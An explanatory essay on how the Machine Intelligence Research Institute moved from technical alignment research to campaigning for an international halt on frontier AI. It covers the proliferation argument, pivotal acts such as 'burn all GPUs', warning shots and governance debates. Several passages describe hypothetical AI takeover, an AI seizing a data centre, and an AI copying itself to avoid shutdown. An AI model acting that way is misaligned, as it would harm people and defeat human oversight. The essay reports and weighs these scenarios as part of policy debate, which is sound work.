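# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came to advocate an international halt to frontier AI

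## What is MIRI, and what was the governance turn it doubted?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. For most of its history it treated that danger as a problem for mathematicians and computer scientists, and its leading figures doubted that governments could contain it. Since 2023 it has prioritized policy, and it now campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI.

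Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines superintelligence (ASI) as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work of advancing them. Alignment is the technical problem of making a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers create today's systems by training, an automatic process in which computers adjust an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the computers perform.

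Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, became chief executive in 2023, taking over the senior role from Nate Soares, who became president. MIRI announced at the same time that Yudkowsky would chair the board, to reflect the weight his views already carried in its strategy. MIRI's *Team* page now lists him as co-founder and board member. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

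MIRI makes that case at greater length in *The Problem* (2024), which starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, so a system that matched the best human scientists would probably soon surpass them. Nobody writes such a system's goals into it line by line. Training produces a mass of numbers, and the developers cannot say why the system makes a given choice. A system that is good at long, complicated tasks will probably acquire persistent goals, because doing such tasks well means working around obstacles in pursuit of a distant end. Developers do not know how to choose those goals. An AI with the wrong ones would still have a use for every resource it could get, including those that people need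 to stay alive, and people could not stop it from taking them. This would not require malice or a human-style wish to dominate, only that the AI be good at pursuing something other than what its makers wanted.

Many people who work on AI risk accept much of this argument but not the confidence behind it. When *The Problem* was discussed on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, critics objected that it relies on AI passing very quickly from human-level to superhuman. One of them estimated that if the transition took three years, an AI takeover would be about three times less likely, because superhuman AI would arrive in a world already full of human-level systems. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a city raising a dragon. The city can learn a good deal while the dragon is small, but it must still guess correctly about the first dragon strong enough to burn the city,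 whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. His opponent answered that a difference between safe and dangerous conditions does not by itself show that the lessons will fail to carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. They did not settle the disagreement. How much of MIRI's policy readers accept will depend a good deal on which side they find more convincing, since a worldwide halt is a drastic response to a risk that a few years of careful testing might reduce.

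### Two decades of changing plans

MIRI's founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, according to the organisation's January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky gave up that assumption when he first looked into what he then called the "Friendly AI problem", and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, a decade before anyone used the word in this sense.

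From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, mainly built communities. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It took its present name in 2013, according to its own timeline. Its main work from that year was "agent foundations", mathematical research into what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose well. One topic was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a mathematical fact that would take too long to work out. Every real machine faces it, but ordinary probability theory, which describes uncertainty about events such as coin tosses, has no good account of it. Another topic was how to give an agent an objective that lets people shut it down without also giving it a reason to cause or prevent the shutdown. The researchers hoped that this kind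 of theory would be ready before anyone needed it, much as probability theory was ready for machine learning.

In 2017 MIRI's leaders concluded from the pace and funding of AI projects that they might have less time than they had thought, and they shifted the organisation's main effort to new, engineering-heavy alignment projects. By December 2020 Soares had written that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale, and publishing its view of the situation along with long dialogues with researchers who disagreed. In 2023 it made policy and communications its top priorities.

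MIRI had reversed itself before 2023. It abandoned its founding premise after about three years, which was arguably a deeper change. In the 2024 update, Bourgon stated as a principle that if an old and typical MIRI belief turns out to be wrong, the organisation should drop it and move on.

### The governance turn

While MIRI worked on mathematics, others with similar fears began to work on politics. The governance turn, from about 2016 to 2022, was the growth of policy institutes, careers advice and grants aimed at the long-term risks of AI. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, laws, processes and institutions that will affect what AI does to society, including those of companies as well as governments.

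Oxford was an early centre of the field. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, drafted a research agenda for it in July 2017 and published the full version, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a year later. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described a new Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) with almost a dozen people. The field was tiny. In 2017, Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* gave a "nearly comprehensive" list of places to do serious research on long-term AI policy. It had eight entries, three of them AI developers (DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI). Brundage estimated that less than 10% of all work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, and the rest with matters such as driverless cars and drones.

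Brundage wrote his guide for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. He argued that policy was "just as important" as technical safety research and more neglected. Even if researchers learned to control a superintelligent machine, he wrote, an arms race or a bad decision about who gets the benefits could still lead to disaster. 80,000 Hours later narrowed its advice to Washington. After talking with federal officials and congressional staff, it argued in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* that a significant number of people should prepare to work on American policy.

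Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It funded GovAI, a Washington think tank called the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and careers advice. Muehlhauser, who described this programme for the funder, explained the hope behind it with a story from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Its authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication, and the senators introduced a bill later that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered the story only as an example of technology governance that greatly reduced a global catastrophic risk, not as a claim that AI resembles loose warheads.

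These groups asked little of governments at the time. Brundage recommended research over advocacy because there were few good proposals to promote, and the grants went mostly to studies, training and networks that might matter later. The sceptics were therefore objecting mainly to the idea that laws and agreements could do much good, rather than to any particular law.

### Four objections, and who held them

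Technical researchers and other sceptics raised four objections:

- States and companies will not manage to restrain AI development together.
- Rules written early will fix bad ideas in place.
- There is no technical standard of safety for a regulator to enforce.
- Policy careers take scarce talent away from alignment research.

It is easy to attribute all four to MIRI, but the published record does not support that.

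MIRI doubted that coordination could hold back a whole world of competitors, but it left room for cooperation among a few leaders. In a September 2021 group chat that MIRI later published, Yudkowsky said that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI within months or a couple of years of the first project, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. A year later, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) cited the world's response to COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that a frightening AI accident would lead governments to act adequately. But when the White House asked for advice on AI in 2016, MIRI recommended incentives for developers to work together, perhaps in multinational collaborations, to discourage a race. And in a preface to the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought some people at the top of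 DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that his gloom was about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them.

People at MIRI also held a version of the objection about standards. In the same chat, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that computers should run AI software only after checking a mathematical proof that it would stay within safe limits, and that governments might eventually require this. Yudkowsky replied that nothing anyone could prove about current systems bore on whether they would kill people. One can prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but the danger never came from those errors. He was answering an engineering proposal, but a law that rested on such proofs would fail for the same reason. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI applied the point to regulation, writing that officials may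 find it hard to tell when it has become safe to move ahead. MIRI was already campaigning for a halt by then, so it still held this doubt after changing its strategy.

The worry about premature rules came mainly from the governance researchers themselves. Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) of a "wide consensus" against proposing concrete policy too soon. He argued that nobody knew whether a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents would help, and that once legislators have passed a law, it is hard to get them to pass its opposite. Muehlhauser worried that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, though it might reduce the risk of catastrophe, might instead raise it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. MIRI came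 close to this position in 2016, when it advised the White House "against broad regulatory interventions" and asked for effort to go into technical research instead. Its stated reasons were that experts disagreed widely about the future of AI and that AI research promised great benefits in the near term, not that early rules would be hard to undo. The government's report that October recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities, and MIRI responded warmly in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

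The complaint about talent has the weakest link to MIRI. The worry was natural, because the field was so small that losing a few researchers would have hurt. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at perhaps 20 to 50, but it concluded that policy was more neglected. Policy recruiters were also looking largely for different people, with backgrounds in law, diplomacy or Chinese politics. The overlap was greatest in the skill Flynn wanted most, a rare ability to turn vague questions into ones that others can research, which is just as badly needed in alignment theory. The closest objection from inside MIRI came after its turn to policy. In a footnote to the 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, dissented, arguing that in the medium to long term research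 was what MIRI did best and that it should keep a substantial focus there. She was disagreeing about how MIRI should spend its effort, so her dissent does not show that MIRI had earlier opposed policy careers.

MIRI's own scepticism thus rested on two claims, that the world would not coordinate and that nobody could say what a safe system was. Both seem to count more against large political projects than small ones, yet MIRI's requests have grown. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a later submission to the American government, asked for more state capacity, coordination with China and restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI. The *Briefing* calls for a globally coordinated ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what is needed to build it, and warns that domestic oversight copied by a few close allies will not be enough.

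In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said he had written fiction about a world coordinated enough to shut down all progress in its computing industry, and added that Earth "was never going to go down that route". MIRI, which had doubted politics as deeply as any organisation in its field, now wants a narrower ban that would stop advances in AI but leave the rest of computing alone. Even that would require rival powers to give up, together and for as long as necessary, a technology that each expects to make it richer and stronger.

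## Why did MIRI expect international coordination on AI to fail?

MIRI's doubts about coordination began with a simple test for any plan to reduce a global risk: how many people have to cooperate before it works? Yudkowsky (2008) applied the test to AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he had drafted two years earlier for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He sorted plans into three kinds:

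- Unanimous strategies need everyone to cooperate, so one person or small group can defeat them.
- Majoritarian strategies need most members of a large group to go along, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the United Nations.
- Local strategies need only enough money, talent and determination in one place to finish a particular task.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones could succeed, but only with decades of work and a good deal of luck. He warned that history books make such efforts look more successful than they are because they mostly cover the movements that won. He usually favored a local strategy, writing that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing politics across the world.

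The kind of plan needed for AI depends on what a single AI can do. If no single AI could cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of well-behaved AIs could protect people from the rest, ordinary politics might be enough. Legislators could require researchers to report how they keep their systems safe, or penalize those whose systems cause damage. It would not matter much if a few people ignored the rules. Yudkowsky compared this to civilization before nuclear and biological weapons, when people who broke the rules could do harm but not endanger the whole world.

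Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed if one bad AI could destroy it and no good AI could prevent people from building such a system. Everyone would have to refrain forever, and given enough time, someone would build it.

He instead thought the most likely situation was one in which the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself rapidly, might gain so large a lead that its goals settled everyone's future, much as humans came to dominate the planet after getting only slightly ahead of chimpanzees. One group could then save the world by building a safe AI first, without needing the rest of the world to agree. The group would have to succeed on its first attempt, which he considered extremely difficult.

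Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate how likely such a sudden jump was, but he preferred to plan for one. If progress turned out to be slow, little would be lost, since the technical work would still be useful. But people who had planned for slow progress would have no second chance if a sudden jump came.

By the same classification, slowing a dangerous technology is a difficult majoritarian project, while halting one "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". MIRI now campaigns for a halt, which its founder once classed as impossible.

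The classification doesn't distinguish between whether a single AI can cause a catastrophe and how many groups can build such an AI, though. Yudkowsky was right that nobody gets to decide the first, but people can partly control the second, because it depends on what the equipment costs, who makes it and who they sell it to. Unanimous agreement is hopeless among a million researchers with ordinary computers, but only very hard among a dozen owners of enormous data centres. In 2006, AI research ran on fairly ordinary machines, so there was little reason to draw this distinction.

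### What MIRI found when it looked at history

In 2013 MIRI tried to test its pessimism against evidence. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* whether leaders in government and business would cope with AI without the special efforts that people like Yudkowsky thought necessary.

He set out an argument for hope, crediting its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. On this argument, progress in fields such as computer vision and speech is mostly smooth, so there will probably be visible signs before AI arrives. Leaders who see the signs will take precautions, as they did against asteroids. Caution is more clearly in their own interests with AI than with climate change. The precautions will work because leaders can find out what the best experts think, and because early AIs can help solve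 the remaining safety problems.

Muehlhauser was still pessimistic, mainly because of how he expected leaders to respond to signs that AI was coming. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signs at more than 10%, which still allowed that signs were likely. But he observed that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he expected their precautions to fall short. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered his own question with "probably not", though he thought it worth further investigation. He also described Yudkowsky as "famously pessimistic" on the subject.

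MIRI then asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policymakers had handled comparable dangers, and promised in advance to publish the whole correspondence whatever he found. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarizes the first results. Sinick and Muehlhauser looked for cases that shared six features with AGI:

- The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has little experience of it.
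- A good outcome requires difficult global coordination.
- Preparation takes a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster.

Sinick found the 2008 financial crisis the most worrying of the cases he examined. A recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, so leaders had good reason to prevent one, but they failed to recognize the problem and coordinate in time. Senior officials ignored warnings from the regulator Brooksley Born about excessive borrowing, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would succeed with AI. He based his account on a single book, by the economist Alan Blinder.

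They learned little from climate change, a more popular comparison. Its harms fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so slow action on climate does not show how policymakers would treat a threat to their own lives. The eradication of smallpox was a triumph of global coordination, but people had known the disease for millennia. Sinick argued that in the Cuban missile crisis, leaders with every reason to avoid all-out nuclear war had handled the situation badly, even if the chance of such a war was only 1%. The case of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was more encouraging. Governments may have dealt with that global risk surprisingly quickly, though Sinick had read only the first hundred pages of a book about it.

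MIRI was right to draw no confident conclusions, because Sinick had looked at only a handful of cases, most of them briefly. Nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA, which bear more directly on whether states can restrain a technology, were still to be studied. The study shows that MIRI investigated the question seriously and found mixed evidence. MIRI's later certainty came more from an argument about how technology spreads than from history.

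### The proliferation argument

Yudkowsky stated that argument most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, which he published in June of that year. With its assumptions spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An AGI above a certain level of ability will kill everyone unless its builders have aligned it, so one careless builder is enough.
2. Powerful chips are already widespread and keep improving, and researchers keep developing and publishing better methods.
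3. Weaker and weaker groups, with smaller shares of the world's computing power, will therefore become able to build such an AGI.
4. If the leading powers all hold back, others will still catch up, so restraint by the leaders only delays the disaster.
5. Only a complete worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline.
6. The world is not going to agree to such a stop.

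Somebody will therefore build AGI, and people will survive only if a careful group solves alignment first and then stops everyone else from building a dangerous system.

Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it as well. He did not derive these figures, but his argument does not depend on them. If the gap were ten years, the leaders would have longer to prepare but would face the same problem at the end. He also pointed out that the large AI developers had not agreed even among themselves to hold back, and gave the example of Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

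He defended the claim about politics mostly elsewhere, including in the 2021 group chat, where he concluded, "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem." He meant that nobody would secure a halt, not that a halt would fail to work.

Yudkowsky's wider pessimism depended heavily on the deadline, because he did not think alignment was impossible. He wrote that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would work out which ideas succeed. But he believed they had to solve the problem before weaker groups caught up, and on the first dangerous attempt. He thought either condition alone would make the problem one of the most threatening in history. A worldwide stop would remove the time limit, but the first attempt would still have to succeed.

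The weakest technical step in the argument is the inference that better technology will let weaker builders make AGI. It holds only if nobody can see or control the means of building AGI. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey that MIRI first issued as a technical report in 2013, Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed proposals to regulate AGI research or give it up. They doubted that governments would support far-reaching surveillance for the sake of AGI risk alone, but observed that the amount required depends on how easily somebody could develop AGI in secret. Several writers had argued that AGI is much easier to hide than a nuclear weapon. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which less intrusive monitoring might detect. Nine years before *AGI Ruin*, a MIRI report had therefore raised one of the main reasons to think a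 ban could be enforced.

### Would a frightening accident change politics?

Yudkowsky doubted that any sign of danger from AI would persuade everyone in time, and Soares doubted that governments would respond well even to a clear one. Both therefore had reason to doubt that fear would lead governments to agree to a stop that seems absurd today, a possibility the proliferation argument left open.

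In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm, which is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors sat in the room and ignored it. People look at each other to find out whether alarm is appropriate, and if everyone is trying to seem calm, everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. Experts do not agree on what the signs of approaching AGI would be, and even the inventors of a technology can badly misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903.

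The later LessWrong post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* illustrates the problem. It defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. Asked for an example, one researcher suggested an AI taking control of a data centre, which would probably be too late. The post also describes a study in which the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The evidence most likely to change the sceptics' minds was an independent finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even that would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%.

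The fire-alarm argument is most convincing about experts and timing. It gives less reason to think the public will stay calm, because people could grow worried gradually as they used one impressive system after another, without any single event that everyone recognized as the alarm.

In October 2022, Soares argued that an AI accident smaller than COVID-19 was unlikely to lead governments to restrain AI, because the pandemic had not led them to ban even the most dangerous gain-of-function research. In this research, virologists alter dangerous viruses in ways that can make them spread more easily or kill more often. COVID-19 had shown how much harm a pandemic can do, and governments could have responded with a ban whether or not such research had caused the outbreak. Soares thought such a ban would be much easier than restraining AI, because few people profit from the research and everybody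 understands why plagues are frightening.

Yudkowsky and Soares still use this argument. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they add that dangerous germs escaped from laboratories fairly regularly before the pandemic despite the rules, and that biosecurity experts had worried about this for years. They would not be surprised if people did little in response to an AI accident, or responded in a way that made things worse.

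The dispute over virus research predates COVID-19. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a meeting in Maryland in early 2012, where federal officials showed the virologist Michael Imperiale drafts of two papers on attempts to alter a deadly bird flu in ways that might let it spread among people. A foreign government had judged one draft too dangerous to send by post or email. American officials had funded the work, which they considered vital preparation for a flu pandemic. This supports the comparison with AI, since the governments that would have to restrain AI also have reasons to want it.

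One problem with treating the lack of a ban on gain-of-function research as proof of what governments cannot do is that few people seem to have campaigned for one. A LessWrong comment, *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, proposed seeking such a ban partly to learn how to ban dangerous AI. The commenter vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity specialists had not made this a priority because they saw easier ways to reduce the risk. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares with much the same point about people in the effective altruism movement who worked on biological risks. If hardly anyone pushed for a ban, its absence is weaker evidence of how governments respond to pressure.

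Soares may also have judged the case too early, since he was writing less than three years after the pandemic began. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* later reported that President Trump was preparing to crack down on this research, after years in which scientists had largely kept the debate among themselves. Action by one government is not an international ban, but it suggests that the political effects of a disaster can take years to appear.

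Soares's readers also disputed how much one case could show. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the future of AI, replied that governments are large and inconsistent, and can succeed at a hard task after failing at an easier one. He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that they would behave sensibly about AGI. Another reader argued that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because many more states had strong reasons to want the bomb. Chan agreed that it had been hard but did not think the success would carry over to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted to keep smaller countries from getting nuclear weapons, and could insist on it because they often protected those countries.

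Sotala offered a general rule that would explain many of the successes. As he remembered it, the researcher Anders Sandberg had studied past bans and concluded that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Manufacturers could replace chlorofluorocarbons with equally good alternatives, and chemical weapons were not very effective in modern war. These examples offer little reassurance about AGI, which many people want very much. However, the rule may be too strong. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that restraint has held back strategically promising technologies in a surprising number of cases. If the essay is right about those cases, some bans have worked even though somebody wanted the technology.

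Others thought Soares was asking too much of a warning. The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah had mainly hoped that an accident would lead AI companies to be more careful and move more people into alignment work. Thomas Larsen estimated that a warning shot had an 80% chance of causing such a shift, and that the shift had a 70% chance of being enough. Together, these figures imply better than even odds of survival once a warning comes, though he thought a warning itself unlikely. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated only a 0.66% chance that warning shots would save a world that was otherwise doomed. He thought warnings were likely, but gave even a well-executed plan only a 5% chance of making the difference. Larsen and Lifland were answering somewhat different questions, but estimates so far apart suggest that nobody had much evidence.

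More attention from governments might also make matters worse. Chan was encouraged that American officials treated AI as a matter of national security. Another reader answered that a government worried about losing to China might build the dangerous system first. Soares's argument applies even if officials take AI very seriously, because they could still race.

Others shared MIRI's pessimism. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI. One was that coordination based on persuading people of the danger was "absurdly ambitious", since it seemed practically impossible to convince even AI professors. Another, a brief version of the proliferation argument, was that slowing progress would gain only a few years before everyone died anyway.

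### The pivotal act

MIRI did not expect treaties or accidents to stop the spread of AGI, so it looked for a plan that didn't depend on them. It later wrote that until recently it had been much more hopeful about using aligned AI to deal with proliferation than about enforcing an international agreement, even though alignment research had made little progress.

The plan centred on what MIRI called a pivotal act, a single action that uses an aligned AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. A careful group would build AGI while few or no others could, and align it well enough to carry out this one very large task. This is a local strategy in the terms of Yudkowsky's chapter. Rival companies and governments would not have to agree to anything, because the group would act before they could build a dangerous AGI of their own.

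Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He did not recommend this, because sending tiny machines through the world to find every chip would be needlessly hard to do safely. He meant the example only as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He also chose it because every pivotal act he knew of was outside what people would accept in public discussion, and he could honestly say he did not advocate this one.

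Yudkowsky insisted that no AI too weak to be dangerous could do something that kept the world safe, though many people hoped one could. Such an AI could improve public debate by posting well-informed scientific arguments online, but this would not stop Facebook's lab from destroying the world six months later. He reasoned that if a task were easy enough for a harmless AI, people could probably do it already. People cannot keep the world safe themselves because the groups they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. An AI that could overcome those groups would have to think of things people could not, which would make it dangerous.

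Pessimism about politics therefore made the technical problem harder. If governments could be trusted to keep everyone else from building AGI, a careful group could stop at a weak, safe system and study it for as long as it liked. Without that help, the group would need a system powerful enough to change the whole world, and it could not practise the decisive act a thousand times first. Yudkowsky thought even a low standard for success was out of reach, so he asked only for an AGI that could carry out that act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

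Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, criticized this approach in an April 2022 post called *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He argued that a laboratory planning to shut down all its competitors by force gives them reason to fear it, which makes them less willing to cooperate and more eager to get to AGI first. Everyone else would also have to trust a small private group that intends to impose its decision on them. Critch thought the argument for acting alone was mistaken too, because a laboratory with a powerful AI could demonstrate what the technology can do, and governments could then take responsibility for controlling it.

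John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied by asking how a demonstration would get the world's governments to prevent dangerous AI together when they had not banned gain-of-function research on viruses. Many readers agreed with him. Yudkowsky answered in *AGI Ruin* that people who find pivotal acts shocking still need some other way to stop the next project, which might destroy the world within six months or three years.

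These replies reasonably answer Critch's proposal that governments should take over, but they don't answer his complaint about races, which does not depend on governments being competent. If announcing a plan to stop everyone else makes rivals move faster, it leaves less time for alignment, and time was what MIRI most lacked. By MIRI's own reasoning, the plan is also dangerous because the group would have to judge, under pressure and without a trial run, whether its own AI was safe enough to use. If it wrongly judged the AI safe, it would cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

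### The premise that could change

The proliferation argument depends mostly on technical questions, such as whether an unaligned AGI would kill everyone, how quickly chips and methods improve, and whether weaker groups can catch up without anyone noticing. The claim that the world will not agree to stop is political and has much weaker support. It rests on a few historical cases, some of which count against it, and on judgements about how people would behave when frightened and in a situation they had never faced.

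The expectation that coordination would fail is also the one premise MIRI would have to revise before it could support a halt. MIRI's technical claims would have to stay, because nobody would need a worldwide ban if AGI were harmless or if only a few cautious groups could ever build it. Yudkowsky's argument already allowed for revising that expectation, since he accepted that a complete halt would remove the deadline.

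MIRI was choosing between two unlikely ways for humanity to survive, an agreement to stop and a technical breakthrough followed by a pivotal act. It could therefore come to favor an agreement without being confident that governments would act. A modest rise in its hopes for politics, or a further fall in its hopes for alignment research, could be enough to make an agreement seem the more likely of the two. But as long as MIRI kept its views about how technology spreads, it could not settle for a treaty that bound only the leading powers. It would expect chips and research to keep advancing everywhere else, so that the treaty bought some time and then failed.

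## What changed MIRI's mind?

MIRI changed its mind over about three years. In December 2020 its leaders gave up on the research that had excited them most, and for two years they had no plan they believed in. In 2023 the public and some politicians took the danger from AI more seriously than MIRI had expected, which gave it some hope that governments might act. By January 2024 it had made an international halt its main goal.

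### The research that failed

In its 2017 research push, MIRI looked for a practical way to build AI without today's training methods, which produce systems whose workings nobody can read. It hoped to make AI that people could understand well enough to align, and it kept most of the details private.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares explained why he and Yudkowsky had given up on the work. He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but he thought progress was too slow. He argued that alignment researchers have to finish before somebody builds AGI, so they are better off dropping a project that moves too slowly. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the underlying theory. Some staff tried to rescue the work, and others left.

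Soares had concluded that MIRI was too slow, not that alignment was impossible. That was already a reason to want more time, which a halt could have provided, but MIRI did not look to governments in 2020. Instead, it considered further research that might combine many different approaches to alignment, commit to a single new one, or carry forward parts of the old theory. MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the other alignment researchers' proposals, so joining somebody else's project had little appeal.

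MIRI cut back while it looked for something better. Its yearly spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to figures it later published. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion still thought that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021, which had involved many people, had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

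### "Death With Dignity"

MIRI's leaders spent much of 2021 and 2022 explaining how bad they thought the situation was. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage that MIRI later quoted, that it looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He said people could hope for a miracle, meaning that some part of his picture of the world would turn out to be wrong in a way that helped.

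On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that people would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He argued that those working on it should stop counting on survival and instead try to improve its odds slightly, so that humanity would at least die having made a better effort.

Yudkowsky defined this kind of dignity mathematically as the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Going from a 1% chance to a 2% chance is therefore worth almost exactly as much as going from 50% to 67%. In any given situation, this measure ranks projects in the same order as the plain probability would. Its advantage is psychological, because it makes a small improvement to a tiny chance look worth the effort.

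He was no more hopeful about politics than about research. He still expected other developers to catch up if the leaders held back, so he did not think the main problem was getting people to listen.

The date confused many readers. At the end of the post, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers that of course it is. A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and this closing answer were jokes. The title was a joke because it called an attitude to bad odds a strategy. The rest was what Yudkowsky honestly believed, apart from some loose phrasing, such as putting the chance of survival at 0%.

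The colleague also denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk or expected its staff to adopt Yudkowsky's way of thinking. The staff did not all share his estimate of the risk either. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put it at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people are too few to show what the whole staff believed, but the lowest estimate still left about a one-in-three chance of avoiding the harm.

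Some readers who accepted the pessimism still disliked the message. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, agreed that humanity was probably doomed and that people should try to improve the odds, but argued that thinking about dying with dignity was depressing and would not help them do so. Morale at MIRI was also low. When Soares handed over the leadership in 2023, MIRI published his admission that he had not seen many hopeful paths in recent years.

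In April 2022, the colleague who had explained the joke still thought that any good surprise would most likely come from alignment research, but the first good surprise that MIRI reported was about the public.

### The surprises of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the more powerful GPT-4 the following March. The two releases impressed some MIRI staff more than expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in method. But they also gave MIRI some hope, because it credited developments like ChatGPT with getting people, including policymakers, to discuss the risk of extinction seriously.

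In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Its hosts had no professional stake in AI safety, and the conversation shook them. In an introduction recorded soon afterwards and included in the *Full Transcript*, one host said that he was still dealing with what he had heard and would need some help. In a follow-up session, he asked Yudkowsky about a remark he attributed to somebody at MIRI: "We've given up hope, but not the fight." The response to the interview pleasantly surprised MIRI's leaders.

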